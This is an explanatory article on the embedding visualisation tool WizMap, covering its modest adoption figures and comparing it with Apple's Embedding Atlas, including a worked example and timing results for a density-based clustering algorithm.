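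Helen and Bob are fictional, so they notice what the authors wanted them to notice. Real users might overlook the "movie" cluster, or see it and draw a different conclusion. A useful study would give participants some maps with real patterns and others whose patterns come only from UMAP or from CLIP's gap between image and text embeddings, and record how often participants check a pattern before they believe it.

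## Adoption and the tools that followed

WizMap has not been tested in a user study, so the best evidence of its usefulness is how much people use it. Public usage figures are modest. Its clearest influence is on Embedding Atlas, a similar tool that Apple released in 2025, which has attracted far more attention.

### Usage and releases

WizMap had 395 stars and 26 forks on the code-sharing site GitHub on 13 August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. A star is roughly a bookmark and a fork is a personal copy of the code, so neither count measures how many people made maps with WizMap.

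Downloads are a closer measure of use, since people need WizMap's Python library to map their own data. The library had 328 downloads in one month around April 2025. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people was probably lower. On npm, a site for JavaScript packages, WizMap had five downloads a week in May 2025. Downloads don't count people who only look at a map, because a finished map opens as an ordinary web page.

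Wang's doctoral thesis gives a much bigger figure, "360k+" users, but this covers WizMap and CNN Explainer together. CNN Explainer probably accounts for most of it, since it alone had over 300,000 visitors. Subtracting would leave at most 60,000 users for WizMap, but that estimate is unreliable because the two counts may have different dates and a visitor isn't necessarily a user.

Wang and colleagues have continued to update the library. Version 0.1.3 came out in January 2024 and was still the latest release in April 2025. By late November 2026 the current version was 0.1.7, which probably came out after mid-2025, because the newest release in June 2026 was less than a year old.

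It is harder to tell what other people have done with WizMap. The project page has a gallery and invites users to submit their own maps. In both October 2024 and late November 2026, the gallery contained only Wang and colleagues' three examples: the DiffusionDB prompts and images, the ACL abstracts and the IMDB reviews. It therefore has no example of an outsider learning something from a WizMap map. Others may still use the tool without submitting their maps, since someone mapping a company's private data would have no reason to do so.

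### Embedding Atlas

Donghao Ren, Fred Hohman, Halden Lin and Dominik Moritz built Embedding Atlas at Apple and presented it in November 2025 at IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference. They write in their paper that tools like WizMap "have pushed the frontier of embedding visualization".

Both tools draw millions of points in a browser, show their density as contours, label regions automatically at several zoom levels, and work inside computational notebooks. Hohman worked on both, so some of these similarities are probably due to direct influence. Other parts of Embedding Atlas have a different origin, such as its linked charts, which rely on Mosaic, a system that Moritz and Jeffrey Heer published in 2023.

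The Apple team wanted to reduce friction, their term for any tedious step between having a dataset and learning something from it. In their example, a fictional analyst named Robin has about 200,000 wine reviews. She drags the file into the browser and picks the column with the descriptions, and the browser computes the embeddings, projects them with UMAP and labels the clusters.

Robin's file also has columns for country, price and score, and Embedding Atlas draws a chart for each one. A selection in any chart filters the map and the other charts. In one published example, selecting the United States, France and Italy and a range of scores leaves 140,732 of 196,630 reviews. Robin plots price against score, selects the cheap wines with high scores, and finds that many of them are French. She then exports her selection to a new file.

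Robin could have made this last discovery in a spreadsheet, without the map, because it comes from two ordinary columns. The linked charts are more useful when a question involves both the text and the columns. Helen, the historian in WizMap's example, could select the cluster of papers on grammar and see in a chart how many were published each year. WizMap's animation shows only how each year's papers are spread over the map.

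The table compares the two tools.

| | WizMap | Embedding Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and projecting embeddings | The user does this first | The browser can do it |
| Input | JSON files from the Python library | CSV, JSON or Parquet files |
| Labels | Keywords for square tiles | Keywords for clusters |
| Contours | Computed in advance | Computed in real time |
| Search | Matches words | Search, plus the nearest neighbours of any point |
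| Other columns | Colours for categories, a slider for dates | Linked charts and a table |
| Comparing datasets | Overlays one group on another | Colours or filters by a column |

Beginners can compute embeddings in the browser without installing Python packages. The Apple team recommends this for demonstrations and lightweight work, and people with larger collections can compute their embeddings elsewhere. Users can also open a local file, whereas WizMap's web version needs the data files to be online.

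Embedding Atlas keeps its data in DuckDB, a database that can run inside a web page. When a user changes a filter, Mosaic sends new queries to the database and updates the charts. If a dataset is too large for the browser's memory, the same interface can connect to a database on a server. WizMap has no such option, so its maps have to fit in the browser's memory.

### The Apple team's evaluation

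The Apple team compared Embedding Atlas with five earlier tools, including WizMap, on eight features. They concluded that most of the earlier tools could draw large datasets but focused on drawing and neglected the other columns. None fully matched Embedding Atlas's combination of automatic labels, contours and search, and almost all needed a server or other backend to compute embeddings and projections.

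These differences are real, but Embedding Atlas was bound to do well in the comparison because the eight features are the ones its team presents as the tool's main features. A list based on WizMap's features would include animation over time and overlays of two datasets, and Embedding Atlas would look less complete.

The Apple team acknowledge that Embedding Atlas has no "first-class support" for comparing datasets, though a user can add a column that records which dataset each item came from and colour the points by it. Someone with Bob's prompts and images could get a rough overlay this way. Embedding Atlas has an advantage here, because the order in which it draws the groups doesn't affect how their overlapping colours blend. Neither this method nor WizMap's overlay puts two maps side by side.

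The team also tested how fast Embedding Atlas draws, using artificial data on an Apple M1 Pro computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. In a view of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, the tool drew up to 4 million points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25, about the frame rate of a cinema film. When it showed density for 5 million points, enlarging the view to 3,840 by 2,160 pixels cut the rate from 46 frames per second to 33.

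The largest map in the WizMap paper has 3.6 million points, which is within the 4 million. The Apple team writes that Embedding Atlas offers "smoother interactivity performance than previous work", but their test can't confirm that because they didn't run WizMap or any other tool for comparison. It shows only that Embedding Atlas is fast enough to be pleasant to use on a good laptop.

They didn't run a user study either, but they plan to give the tool to working data analysts and report what happens. Robin, like Helen and Bob, is fictional, so there is still no direct evidence that linked charts help people reach better conclusions than WizMap does.

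Apple's Embedding Atlas seems to have attracted more interest than WizMap. Ecosyste.ms listed 3,369 stars and 160 forks for it, probably in 2025. That is more than eight times as many stars as WizMap had in August 2024, though Apple's name may explain part of the difference.

### Finding clusters from density

Wang and colleagues suggested that future tools could summarise clusters instead of square tiles, and Embedding Atlas does this. *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections* (Ren, Hohman and Moritz, 2025) describes a fast way to find the clusters. The three-step algorithm starts from a density surface like the one behind WizMap's contours, usually on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

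1. **Climb to the nearest peak.** From each pixel, the algorithm moves to whichever neighbouring pixel has the highest density, and repeats this until no neighbour is higher. All the pixels that lead to the same peak form one cluster.
2. **Merge minor peaks.** If a cluster's peak is very close to its boundary with another cluster, the algorithm joins the two. Such a peak is probably only a little higher than the boundary, so a person looking at the map wouldn't notice it as a separate group.
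3. **Cut off sparse edges.** The algorithm removes every pixel whose density is less than a tenth of its cluster's highest density.

A single row of 11 pixels is enough to show how this works. Suppose their densities are

0, 3, 10, 7, 8, 4, 0.6, 1, 3, 6, 2.

The three peaks have densities 10, 8 and 6. The pixel with density 7 lies between the 10 and the 8, and it climbs to the 10 because that is the higher neighbour. The first step gives three clusters: (0, 3, 10, 7), (8, 4, 0.6) and (1, 3, 6, 2). The second step merges the second cluster into the first because its peak of 8 is at its edge. The peak of 6 is two pixels from its cluster's boundary, so its cluster stays separate, assuming that is far enough. In the third step, the merged cluster has a cutoff of 1, a tenth of its peak density, and loses the pixels with densities 0 and 0.6. The other cluster has a cutoff of 0.6 and loses nothing.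 The final clusters are (3, 10, 7, 8, 4) and (1, 3, 6, 2).

Because each cluster has its own cutoff, the algorithm can keep a small, faint cluster next to a dense one, as long as the small cluster has its own density peak. If the density calculation smooths the small cluster into the slope of the big one, the algorithm can't recover it.

Ren and colleagues label each cluster by tracing its outline, approximating the shape with rectangles, and querying the database for the words in the texts inside those rectangles. They score the words with a version of BERTopic's c-TF-IDF.

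### How fast the clustering is

Ren and colleagues timed the algorithm on an M1 Pro MacBook Pro. One of their three datasets was the collection of 63,000 ACL abstracts from the WizMap paper. They compared the algorithm with supercluster, a library from the mapping company Mapbox that groups points on geographical maps.

| Data | Points | Density | Clustering | Total | supercluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
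| ACL abstracts | 63,000 | 41 ms | 55 ms | 96 ms | 269 ms |
| UltraChat conversations | 200,000 | 32 ms | 52 ms | 84 ms | 913 ms |
| ImageNet pictures | 1.28 million | 35 ms | 55 ms | 90 ms | 5,611 ms |

The clustering takes about as long for a million points as for 63,000 because it always works on a million pixels. The number of points affects only the density calculation, which the graphics processor does quickly. On the ACL abstracts, standard Python versions of older clustering methods took from one second to more than a minute.

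The comparison with supercluster isn't entirely fair, because Ren and colleagues ran their own method as native code in Rust, a fast programming language, and supercluster in JavaScript. Still, the difference in language wouldn't explain why supercluster's time grew twentyfold from the smallest dataset to the largest while their method's time stayed flat.

There is less evidence on the quality of the clusters. Ren and colleagues show the two methods' clusters for the UltraChat data side by side and judge them similar, but they don't measure how well either set matches the groups people would draw.

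The 55 milliseconds here is only for finding the clusters, so it isn't comparable to the 55 seconds that Wang and colleagues report for WizMap, which is for labelling. Ren and colleagues needed about 36 seconds to label 250 clusters in the UltraChat data at two zoom levels, or roughly 5,600 texts per second, against about 33,000 for WizMap. But WizMap was probably summarising short image prompts, while UltraChat consists of whole conversations. WizMap also counted words in Python, whereas Ren and colleagues used a database in a browser. Nobody has timed both methods on the same texts.

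### Clusters compared with tiles

Density clusters avoid the main problems with WizMap's fixed tiles, which can split a group that lies across a tile boundary or join two groups that share a tile. Rotating the map would hardly change the clusters.

An advantage of tiles, however, is that small ones fit exactly inside larger ones, so a reader who zooms in moves from a region to one of its parts. Ren and colleagues' algorithm produces a single flat list of clusters. To get labels for several zoom levels, Ren and colleagues suggest running it again with narrower or wider bumps in the density calculation. But a small cluster from one run can lie across the boundary between two large clusters from another, so the program can't simply add up the small clusters' words to label the large ones, as WizMap does with tiles.

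Tiles also cover the whole map, while the third step of the clustering leaves sparse areas without any cluster. Leaving these areas unclustered makes the map cleaner but less helpful to readers interested in outliers.

Ren and colleagues chose to find clusters on the flat map instead of in the original embeddings. They argue that people interpret the groups they can see, and that clusters from the original space can overlap once projected, which would make their labels confusing. They acknowledge that clusters found on the map may not match those in the original data. If UMAP has split one group of similar texts in two, the algorithm will label each half as a separate cluster, which may make the false split more convincing.
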